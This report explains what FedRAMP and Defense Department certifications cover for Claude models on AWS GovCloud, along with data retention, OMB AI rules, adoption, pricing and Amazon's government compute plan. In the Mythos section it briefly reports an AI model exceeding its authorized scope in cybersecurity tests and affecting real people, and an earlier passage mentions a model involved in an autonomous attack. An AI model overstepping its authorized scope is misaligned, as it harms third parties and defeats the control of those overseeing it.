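# Claude in AWS GovCloud and the Federal Use of Frontier AI

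## What a federal cloud authorization certifies

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, AI systems that read and write text. US government agencies can run some Claude models on sensitive but unclassified data through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock lets customers call models from several developers while AWS runs the servers. For government work, it runs in AWS GovCloud (US), two cloud regions that AWS keeps isolated from its ordinary ones. The first Claude models there gained approval under two government security schemes in May 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). Both approvals concern the security of the cloud service around the model. Federal rules leave the quality of the model's answers to the agency that uses it.

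Only AWS staff who are US citizens may administer GovCloud, whether on site or through software, according to AWS's user guide. The restriction matters most for work under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which limit who may see technical data about weapons. Showing a missile drawing to a foreign national can count as an export even if the drawing never leaves the country. AWS's staffing rule removes one way this could happen, and the customer is responsible for the others. According to AWS's *Maintaining U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) Compliance*, a customer with ITAR data needs its own compliance programme and a valid registration with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office for arms exports. The account owner must be a US person (a citizen or green card holder), but the people who use an application in GovCloud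 need not be, so a contractor has to keep its own foreign engineers away from the data. AWS also forbids putting export-controlled details in the settings of a Bedrock evaluation job, including the names of storage folders.

### One assessment, many decisions

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) was created in 2011 so that assessors could check a cloud service once and many agencies could then use the results.

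The provider starts by choosing a baseline, a minimum set of security controls from a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. Many of the controls cover mundane matters, such as how the provider manages accounts, what happens after repeated failed logins, who can connect remotely, and whether staff have had security training. Until 2026 there were three baselines, Low, Moderate and High, and the choice depended on how much harm a breach could do. High is for systems where the harm could be severe or catastrophic.

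Next the provider documents how it meets each control and brings in an independent assessor, usually a firm that FedRAMP recognises, to check. Under FedRAMP's current rules (FedRAMP, 2026), that assessment can be at most three months old when the provider applies for any of the established levels, and the provider must have verified its whole package within the previous seven days. FedRAMP itself makes the final assessment. On the older of two routes, an agency must also sponsor the service, complete its own authorization first and send FedRAMP the signed letter. Afterwards, independent assessments recur every year and the provider reports every quarter. If a service at the top level has a serious incident, the provider has 15 minutes to send a first notice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

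Other agencies can reuse the evidence in the authorization package. The statutory definition that FedRAMP (2026) adopts describes the package as the information an agency needs to decide whether to authorize a system. To authorize it, an agency official grants an authorization to operate (ATO), accepting the risk of running a particular system for a particular purpose. A second agency that wants the same cloud service can read the same package and skip inspecting the data centre, but it must still judge its own system, choose its own controls and monitor the result. It can also refuse authorization on the same evidence.

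FedRAMP changed its vocabulary in 2026 because, as it explained in *What's Changing in 2026*, "far too many people both inside and outside government" took its authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole government. It now issues a "certification" and leaves the word "authorization" to the agencies. It also replaced the baseline names with classes, after first proposing numbered levels. Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C and High became Class D, with a new Class A for providers at the start of the process. The old names also caused confusion because agencies must assign a Low, Moderate or High impact level to each of their own systems, and a product labelled "High" could look as if that step had already been done. The rules took effect on 4 July 2026 and become mandatory for existing certificates on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP High remains the more familiar name for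 Class D.

FedRAMP tells providers that a class reflects the depth of information in the package, not the "security level" of the product. The top class used to be called High, though, and FedRAMP elsewhere describes the classes as rising from minimal to significant assurance. The two descriptions are consistent if assurance means how much evidence an agency can review.

### The Defense Department's impact levels

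The Department of Defense (DoD), which now calls itself the Department of War, has its own scale for rating cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The scale has no level 1 or 3 because the department merged those levels into their neighbours.

| Level | Data | Example | AWS regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity information | Text for a recruiting website | Ordinary US regions and GovCloud |
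| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy protects | A service member's medical record | GovCloud |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified data in national security systems | Unclassified logistics data in a system that supports combat operations | GovCloud |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | An operational plan with a Secret marking | AWS Secret Region |

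AWS lists Bedrock as cleared at all four levels. The listing covers the service as a whole, so clearance at IL6 does not mean that a particular Claude model runs in the Secret Region. A military command that wants to use Bedrock also needs an ATO for its own system, just as a civilian agency does.

### What the certificate covers for a model

AWS lists Bedrock as certified at Class D in GovCloud and Class C in its ordinary US regions, in a list last updated on 11 November 2026. According to a footnote, the certification for models that AWS hosts covers secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring capabilities. An agency therefore gets evidence about how AWS runs the model and protects the data sent to and from it.

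All five items concern the environment in which the model runs. That environment could meet all of them even if the model got every question about disability law wrong. None of the items covers accuracy, bias, whether a user could persuade the model to help with a crime, or alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend.

AWS lists models under the certification individually. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* named nine Claude models in May 2026, with separate columns for the ordinary regions and GovCloud. It therefore matters whether a model in GovCloud is only available, meaning that customers can call it, or also approved, meaning that it is listed under FedRAMP High or IL4/5. Nothing in the footnote indicates that a model's listing means assessors examined how it behaves.

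FedRAMP's incident reporting rules have the same limits. A provider must report an incident that affects, or probably affects, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, meaning whatever an agency and its users put into the service. That would include a leaked prompt, but normally not a wrong answer to a properly protected prompt, because the agency's data is still intact and private.

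*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies gained access to GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026 through a FedRAMP-authorized version of ChatGPT, weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. A certificate for the hosting service can be sound even when the model's conduct is an open question, so the release is not evidence that FedRAMP failed. An agency that wants to assess the model's conduct needs other evidence.

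### Who can see the prompts

Bedrock puts AWS between the developer and the customer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each developer's models in a dedicated deployment account that AWS maintains and the developer cannot access. An agency's prompt travels over AWS's network to the running copy of the model, and the answer returns the same way. Anthropic therefore trains and supplies Claude but cannot access the copy an agency is using, which bears on the later court dispute over how much control the company keeps.

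AWS also states without qualification on the same page that Bedrock stores no prompts or outputs and that no human has access to them. This is out of date for the newest Claude models. When Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. Data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS's boundary, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

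AWS has since withdrawn that condition. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* said that for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and Anthropic receives nothing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specifies that for Fable 5 and 5.1, software scans all traffic for abuse, and only what an automated classifier flags can go to a human reviewer. Some customers qualify for an exemption from retention, but AWS currently promises it only until the end of 2026.

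Claude Opus 4.8, which AWS offers in GovCloud, permits zero retention. An agency can also set a policy across all its accounts that blocks any other setting, but it then loses access to models that require human review. The technical separation is real, but some of its terms differ by model and can change from month to month. An agency that settled its privacy questions in May on the understanding that developers never see prompts would have had to reopen them in June before using the newest model.

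Although Anthropic cannot read an agency's prompts on Bedrock, its usage policy can still limit what the agency does with Claude. AWS runs automated checks for breaches of its own terms and of the developers' usage policies, and it can suspend a customer who does not comply.

### The rules on how AI behaves

Agencies are responsible for the questions that certification doesn't cover, mainly under memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. In April 2025, the White House released M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, together with M-25-22, which governs how they buy it (White House, 2025).

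M-25-21 centers on high-impact uses of AI, those in which the system's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to important services. According to the legal briefing *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives 15 April 2026 as the date by which agencies had to bring every high-impact system into compliance or shut it down.

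Under M-25-22, which applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, an agency should determine at the start of a purchase whether it involves high-impact AI. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes an exception for national security acquisitions, which puts much of the Defense Department's buying outside the memorandum.

OMB's third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), specifically concerns large language models. It is based on two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models include these principles, and to give users a way to report outputs that violate them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it, so it is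 still in force in late 2026. Its requirements are mostly contractual. A clause requiring truthful answers gives an agency grounds for a complaint when answers are wrong, but agency staff still have to notice the errors.

Much depends on which uses an agency counts as high-impact, and officials have some discretion over that. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact and so doesn't need the extra risk management. Many people would have guessed the opposite, since hiring decisions materially affect applicants. The reading makes more sense if the tool only supports a human who decides, but the same argument could be made for a great many tools.

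### An assistant for benefit claims

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants an assistant for its claims examiners. The assistant will read a claimant's file, including medical records and earnings history, summarise the evidence and draft a letter for the examiner to edit. The agency picks an approved Claude model on Bedrock in GovCloud.

AWS has already done much of the security work. It guards the buildings, restricts administration to US citizens, maintains the encryption and keeps Anthropic out of the deployment account. The agency's security staff can read the evidence in the certification package, and they inherit these controls when they document their own system.

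The assistant itself is that system, and nobody has assessed it yet. AWS says customers control access to the content in their own accounts, so the agency must make sure that examiners can open only the files on their own dockets. It must also decide how sensitive the whole system is, which logs to keep and for how long, and what retention setting to use for the medical records that will pass through the prompts. One of its officials then decides whether to sign an ATO for the assistant.

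The model developer's usage policy should also be read early in the project. Developers may restrict uses such as automated decision-making, and AWS advises public sector customers not to build on a model whose provider does not permit the intended use. Some restrictions are absolute, and others have an exception process. A policy that prohibits a tool from denying claims by itself may still allow one that summarises claims for an examiner.

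The agency also needs to know whether the assistant is any good. The same AWS guidance describes testing on the customer's own data as the only reliable way to find out. This agency could run the assistant on a few hundred closed claims and have experienced examiners mark what the summaries missed. It would also want to know whether the errors affect some claimants more than others, such as those whose records are handwritten or in Spanish. Suppose a summary leaves out a heart condition and a hurried examiner denies the claim. Every control the agency inherited from AWS has still worked, since the prompt travelled securely and the right person saw it, so there is no incident to report to FedRAMP.

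M-25-21 requires such tests if the summary is a principal basis for the decision. The agency could argue that it is not, because the examiner has the full file and makes the decision. That is fair for examiners who read the file, but fewer will when the queue is long and the summary is usually right. The agency would be wise to measure how often examiners open the underlying records before it relies on this argument. If the use is high-impact, the agency must also complete an impact assessment and continue to monitor the system, and the memorandum calls for human oversight and a route of appeal.

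Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI material can become a federal record when an agency relies on it to make a decision, and the agency may dispose of that record only on an approved schedule. The zero-retention setting on Bedrock protects the claimant's privacy by keeping no copy of the summary there, so the agency may have to save one itself if the summary helped decide the claim.

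## How Claude models were approved and adopted, 2025 to 2026

### The first approval

On 23 May 2025, AWS announced that four language models on Bedrock in GovCloud had gained approval at FedRAMP High and at the Defense Department's IL4 and IL5, the levels for sensitive unclassified data. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

The approval also covered four Bedrock features. Knowledge Bases lets a model draw on an agency's documents, Agents lets it work through a task in several steps, Guardrails lets the agency add its own filters, and Model Evaluation helps the agency choose between models. An assistant for benefit claims might need most of these. If the approval had covered only the models, the agency would have had to build and secure the other parts itself.

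The companies publicised the approval on 11 June, during AWS's annual summit in Washington. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* called the company "the first cloud provider" to achieve FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 authorizations for Claude and Llama. The claim did not cover models from other developers, such as OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), published the same day, listed Google Cloud's Vertex AI as another service where agencies could use Claude at FedRAMP High, though only at IL2 on the military scale. AWS's lead was therefore in military work at IL4 and IL5.

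Some of the publicity overstated what the approval allowed. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in AWS's post that Claude could now assist defense agencies with "their most sensitive missions". But IL4 and IL5 exclude classified data, so the approval did not cover many of those missions. Anthropic's offering for them was Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work that it had launched a week earlier, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025).

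The approved models were also older than Anthropic's newest ones. The company said only that it might add Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models later.

### How long agencies wait for a new model

The wait for new Claude models in GovCloud has since become much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached Bedrock's ordinary regions in September 2025, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025), and AWS added it to GovCloud on 10 November (AWS, 2025). The table's GovCloud dates for two of the 2026 releases come from AI Radar's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available on Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud* (2026), an automated summary of AWS's announcements.

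| Model | Ordinary AWS regions | GovCloud | Delay | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | At least 41 days | AWSInsider, AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 33 days | AWS, AI Radar |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 23 days | AWS, AI Radar |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 1–15 August 2026 | 8 to 22 days | AWS, AWS |
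| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None | AWS, AWS |

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 30 November 2026, but only for customers Anthropic has vetted, so its date is not comparable with the others.

Government customers waited about six weeks for a new model in the autumn of 2025, but by September 2026 they could use one on the day of its commercial release. Five releases are too few to establish a policy, and the table can include only models that reached GovCloud.

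The newest model can be harder for an agency to adopt than an older one. AWS (2026) noted that Anthropic had designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", so extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever a customer uses it. Opus 5, by contrast, runs on Bedrock with zero data retention by default. An agency with strict privacy terms might reasonably choose Opus 5, even though it is older and less capable.

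An agency must also enable the model before using it. AWS (2026) described a two-account procedure for Opus 4.8. An administrator first accepts the licence in a commercial AWS account linked to the agency's GovCloud account, because the licence can't be accepted in GovCloud. A GovCloud administrator then enables the model and gives the application permission to call it. The agency's prompts and the model's answers stay inside GovCloud.

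### Available before approved

The GovCloud dates in the table are when each model became available. AWS's announcements of these releases give no dates for approval at FedRAMP High or IL4/5, and a model can be available for some time before it has either approval.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the usual order of availability first, then approval. AWS made it available in GovCloud on 3 June 2026 (AWS, 2026), and it gained approval 22 days later, on 25 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Two open-weight OpenAI models, which anyone can download and run, and four of NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained approval the same day.

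AWS (2026) reported these approvals in its GovCloud newsletter for the second half of June. The same issue introduced Claude Opus 4.8, but only as "now available". A Navy logistics office allowed to use only IL5-approved models could have started using GPT-5.4 that week, but would have had to wait for Opus 4.8 even though the model appeared in its Bedrock console.

Anthropic tells public sector customers that the certifications apply to cloud services, not to models, so a customer could reasonably assume that any Claude model is covered as soon as it appears in GovCloud. AWS's model-by-model list is the better guide because AWS holds the certification.

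Anthropic has since drawn a similar distinction. *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026), published on 27 October, described Claude on Bedrock as authorized for FedRAMP High, "with select models authorized" for IL4 and IL5 in GovCloud, but did not name the models. AWS's list of May 2026 included no Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation, and AWS marked at least four of the nine Claude models listed as approved at FedRAMP High. The original approval covered two of those, so at least two more must have gained approval in the following year, a much slower pace than that of new releases.

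An agency official can still accept the risk of using an unapproved model unless the agency's own rules forbid it, but will have less existing evidence to rely on. An agency with work at FedRAMP High or IL5 should check AWS's current list for the exact model version before anyone builds on it.

The approvals of rival models also gave agencies alternatives to Claude. AWS (2026) promoted the OpenAI and NVIDIA models as a way to avoid "betting on a single provider". It added two more OpenAI models in August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An agency whose software works with several models can switch if one developer's terms, prices or standing with the government change. It would still need to test the replacement, since a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with GPT-5.4.

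### Mythos and the vetting of security teams

Mythos is Anthropic's most advanced model for cybersecurity. When Mythos 5.1 came out, AWS (2026) described it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, but with its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic restricts Mythos because those abilities are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. A security team may ask for a working exploit to prove that a flaw in its own system is real, and a criminal could send the same prompt.

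Anthropic therefore vets security teams before they can use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud. An agency's account owner or administrator must apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program on the team's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026) that there are other eligibility conditions besides the review. The program also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which were already available in the region. Approved teams get versions of these two models with cybersecurity safeguards adjusted to reduce refusals of legitimate requests.

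In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could find and patch flaws in important software. By August, vetted defenders could use Opus and Sonnet with reduced safeguards, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised them Mythos-class access later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reorganised the programme into three tiers on 6 October so that teams can apply for the level of access that suits their work.

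This gives Anthropic an unusual role in a government system, because it could still turn a team down after an agency official had signed an ATO for a system that uses Mythos. But the same vetting probably made the release possible, since Anthropic would be unlikely to offer these capabilities to every GovCloud customer. GovCloud is also the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on workloads subject to ITAR, the rules on exporting weapons technology, so a defense contractor could now have it examine the code of a missile guidance system.

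The evidence that Mythos helps defenders comes mostly from the organisations that used it. Some participants in the early programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. They verified the vulnerabilities themselves, and 凤凰网 noted that no independent party had audited the total. The total also doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or how many have been fixed.

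Booz Allen, a large government contractor, reported that one of its analysts used an early version of Mythos to review eight production systems in twelve days. The code was spread over 138 repositories. Booz Allen estimates that a larger team would have needed several months without the model. Nobody ran that slower review for comparison, but even if the estimate is several times too high, the time saved would be large.

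However, the same news report says that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had exceeded its authorized scope in 9 of 43 experiments on its cybersecurity abilities, affecting real people and organisations. This matters to an agency that plans to use the model on its own systems. Anthropic can verify that a security team is legitimate, but the team still has to keep the model within its authorized scope.

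### Other routes to Claude

Agencies can also buy Claude directly from Anthropic through Claude for Government, an application with its own FedRAMP High authorization. It suits agencies that want a finished product, while Bedrock and Vertex AI are for those that want to build their own tools.

Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes the July 2026 public beta that added coding and office tools to the application. The model runs in the authorized environment, while the conversation history stays on the agency's computer. Administrators get audit logs and documents to support an ATO. Anthropic made the product generally available on 30 September. It has no web or mobile version, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*.

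A model's status can differ between these routes. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of global public sector, said in September that Fable 5.1 was available in Claude for Government and that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it". Her statement covers Anthropic's application but does not establish whether the same model is approved on Bedrock in GovCloud. The week before, AWS had announced only that the model was available there.

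Customers must still use Bedrock to process ITAR data with Claude, according to Anthropic's guidance. The guidance also states that Claude is available in AWS's Secret Region, which holds classified data, but does not specify which models.

### How much government uses Claude

According to Anthropic, about 500 federal, state and local government organisations were using Claude by late October 2026. Usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, and the number of weekly Claude for Government users had risen about eightfold since February.

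These are the company's own figures, and they cover every route to Claude without separating out use in GovCloud. The growth rates are given without starting points, so a 20-fold rise could mean that use went from negligible to modest or from modest to very large. In the count of organisations, a town office with three accounts counts the same as a federal department with thousands. The civilian figure excludes the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, but it is still good evidence that the dispute did not stop Claude from spreading elsewhere in government.

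In one example from Anthropic, Utah gave Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to 34 developers in ten state agencies for a four-week pilot. Four-fifths had it working within 30 minutes. By the end, 71% reported saving at least 20 hours, or about five hours a week. The developers estimated the savings themselves, and Anthropic reports no comparison group, so the true figure could be lower.

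In the other example, a federal team used Mythos to find and patch a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical production system. The work took about two days. A human penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, had missed the flaw a month earlier. One success cannot show how often Mythos finds flaws that people miss, or how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic published this story a month before Mythos reached GovCloud, so the team must have used another route, which shows that the company's adoption figures include use outside GovCloud.

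### From one dollar to paying by use

Price was hardly an obstacle for federal agencies until the autumn of 2026. They could get Claude for Government for $1 under a promotional agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, while Anthropic's standard list price was $60 per user per month. The offer was due to end on 30 September, but Anthropic extended it by a month.

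On 27 October, GSA and Anthropic replaced it with a 40% discount on the normal price of usage, with no minimum purchase. State, local, tribal and territorial governments are also eligible. The discount applied immediately to purchases from Anthropic, but the company said it would reach purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months", so agencies that used Claude through Bedrock had to wait.

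Anthropic estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, agencies would have to buy Claude usage with a list price of $2.5 billion, for which they would pay $1.5 billion. The estimate therefore implies very large sales, and Anthropic did not say over what period.

Under the new terms, agencies pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Long documents and answers cost more, and an agent that works on a software project for hours can use far more tokens than an employee who asks for a summary. The research firm Gartner warns that these costs are hard to predict because vendors do not make clear how they calculate and bill token use (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, adds that a small group of heavy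 users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

This is a particular problem for a federal agency, which plans its budget long in advance and may not spend more than Congress has appropriated. A company can find extra money mid-year much more easily if its engineers take to a new tool. Claude for Government partly addresses the problem by selling agencies usage in fixed amounts with a hard cap. Administrators can also set limits for groups of users and receive warnings before the balance runs low. But if an agency buys too little, its staff could lose access in August, weeks before the new fiscal year begins.

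## Amazon's plan for up to $50 billion of government computing

On 24 November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It planned to break ground in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across the AWS GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Amazon promised agencies access to Claude, its own Nova models and open-weight models, along with tools for training and adapting models. The hardware would include NVIDIA chips and Amazon's Trainium chips.

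Deseret News (2025) noted that Amazon had not disclosed where it would build, how it would power the sites or over what period it would spend the money. Amazon also did not name any agency that had committed to using the new capacity or break down the total by the three kinds of region. The $50 billion is a ceiling, so Amazon could spend much less and still keep its promise, though it stated the 1.3-gigawatt figure more firmly.

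Amazon mentioned no government contract or appropriation behind the plan, so it appears to be spending its own money and expecting sales. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) lists several large contracts AWS already holds, including C2E with the intelligence agencies and the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability with the Defense Department. These contracts only let agencies order computing, and no agency has announced an order for this capacity.

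Amazon is also subsidizing agencies' moves to its cloud. In August 2025 it agreed to $1 billion in discounts across the federal government, and on 30 June 2026 it offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030. The offers suggest that Amazon still has to attract some of the demand for its cloud, at least for the older systems that agencies have been slow to move.

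### What 1.3 gigawatts measures

Amazon's plan would add 1.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which is the most electricity the new sites could draw at once. Route Fifty's *AWS to invest $50B in AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers* (2025) mistakenly described this as electricity generation. Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, compared the plan with the Hoover Dam at a company conference in December 2025. He put the dam's output at about 2 gigawatts, according to the automated transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. At full load, the new sites would use about two-thirds of that.

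A typical large data centre has a capacity of 50 to 100 megawatts, according to heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, so the plan equals 13 to 26 of them. Gigawatts don't measure how much computing the sites will do, because newer chips usually do more work with the same electricity. If Amazon fills a building in 2029, agencies should get more computing from each megawatt than if it fills it in 2026.

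Dividing $50 billion by 1.3 gigawatts gives about $38 billion per gigawatt. This is a rough upper estimate because Amazon may not spend the full amount.

The sum is modest compared with the rest of Amazon's budget. The company expects $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That total includes robots and satellites as well as data centres. At the 2026 rate, Amazon spends $50 billion in less than three months. Spread over five years, the government plan would cost $10 billion a year, or under 5% of Amazon's 2026 capital spending. Levy called the plan the largest federal technology investment in Amazon's history, but the company could afford it without changing its other plans. Investors would also be unlikely to notice much if Amazon postponed it.

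### Why approval is not enough

An approved model is of little use to an agency if it stops responding when demand is high. AWS limits how much each customer can send to a model, and for a while the limits on Claude were much tighter in GovCloud than elsewhere. On 12 February 2026, AWS raised the default quota for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud 25-fold, to 5 million tokens and 1,000 requests a minute, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026). The new quota matched the one in the commercial regions.

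The old limit, which applied for GovCloud customers' first three months with the model, was therefore about 200,000 tokens a minute. If the benefits agency's assistant had to read claim files of 50,000 tokens each, it could read four a minute under that limit. That might be enough for a pilot with a dozen examiners, but not for a national office. The new quota is 25 times larger and allows 100 files a minute.

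The quota increase came too soon to result from the $50 billion plan, under which construction was due to start that year. AWS can raise a quota by installing more chips, using existing ones better, or accepting a greater risk of congestion, and it did not say which it had done. A quota only limits what a customer may request and doesn't reserve any chips.

In June 2026, AWS (2026) began letting GovCloud customers reserve servers with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Each reservation can cover up to 64 servers for as long as six months and can be made up to eight weeks ahead. This suits an agency that wants to train or adapt its own model, or one that expects a surge in demand, such as a tax agency in April. A reservation doesn't replace model approval or an ATO.

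### Running AI in the classified regions

Amazon's plan also covers regions for classified data, where extra capacity is harder to find. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and added a second Secret region, Secret-West, in October 2025. The Top Secret regions are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. AWS's *Cloud computing for classified workloads at mission speed* describes the Secret cloud as accredited for IL6 and under the intelligence agencies' security directive, and lists generative AI among its services.

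AWS must install enough chips inside its classified regions to meet peak demand, because an intelligence agency can't send Secret documents to a commercial data centre when computing runs short, whereas a company can often move excess work from one commercial region to another. Many of the classified chips will sit idle at quieter times because AWS can't rent them to ordinary customers. Classified capacity is thus likely to be scarcer and more expensive to provide than commercial capacity, so Amazon's plan has a clearer purpose in the classified regions than in GovCloud.

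Demand for these regions is growing. On 30 June 2026, NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud environment with AWS for Secret and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Restricted Data is a legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. According to Amazon, this is the first cloud environment authorized to process such data across the whole agency, and it will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science.

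AWS opened its Secret cloud to defense contractors' own classified work on the same day, with Northrop Grumman as the first user. Contractors previously had to build and maintain their own secure computers for such work. AWS expects setting up a classified environment to take days instead of months.

None of this shows how much classified work involves Claude or any other language model. Amazon reports that CIA analysts use language models for translation and repetitive tasks, but doesn't say which models or how heavily. Much of the new capacity could go to simulations that don't need a language model.

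### Progress by the end of 2026

Amazon planned to break ground in 2026, but by early December no public report had named a site or recorded the start of construction. This is weak evidence of delay, because Amazon has reasons not to disclose where it will keep Secret data. But a project of this size needs permits and large connections to the electricity grid, which tend to attract local attention eventually.

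The company has kept promoting the plan. At its Washington summit on 30 June, Levy repeated the $50 billion figure and said that "the goal is to provide 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity". In the original announcement, the company had said the investment "will add" nearly that amount. One word in a speech is weak evidence of a change in the plan, but Levy gave no dates or sites that would have made the commitment firmer. In its GovCloud newsletter for late October, AWS still described the investment as "up to $50 billion". It also invited agencies and national laboratories to a session on 17 November about how to reserve capacity in "supercomputing pods", but did not specify whether the pods would use new data centres or existing ones.

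In the first half of June, AWS added servers with NVIDIA's B200 chips to GovCloud's eastern region. It has not attributed them to the $50 billion plan, and a cloud provider would need to renew its equipment even without the plan.

AWS and NVIDIA made the most specific commitment on 26 August, when they announced that they would build "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs for the US government. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the factories will handle data at IL6 and above. The government's share is about 5% of the 2 million NVIDIA GPUs that AWS will add worldwide in 2027 and 2028.

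It is unclear how this relates to the November 2025 plan. If each GPU needs 2 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them would use 200 to 300 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the 1.3 gigawatts. But they may not count towards that total, because some could end up in government buildings if the federal version works like AI Factories, which AWS launched in December 2025. Levy explained at the time that AI Factories customers supply the building and power, while AWS installs and runs the equipment. Amazon said the federal chips would run on its "secure infrastructure", which could mean either arrangement, and named no sites or agencies.

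### Amazon's case and the objections

Levy argued for the plan on the grounds that agencies struggle to build enough computing themselves. A supercomputer can take years to build and is complicated to use, and agencies now also want to train and run large language models. Amazon says that combining AI with simulation could give scientists results in hours instead of weeks or months, and that defense and intelligence staff could use it to search satellite images and sensor data for threats. In SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025), AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that AI would help the government "slim down" and cut costs.

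These are a seller's forecasts, and Amazon published no tests to support them. Levy gave one example already in use: the Navy has AI agents in GovCloud, at IL5, that search submarine maintenance records and fill in official forms. He said a process that took weeks now takes hours. If so, that is a large gain for the Navy, but it is weaker support for adding 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, because the system runs on computers AWS already had.

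Greg Herweg of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons and research laboratory that uses AWS, said at the same event that his colleagues no longer object that the cloud is too slow or not secure enough. The remaining worries are cost and loss of control. He expects the laboratory to keep some computers on site for the foreseeable future, alongside the new capacity from Amazon, and said nobody has yet solved the problem of combining the two.

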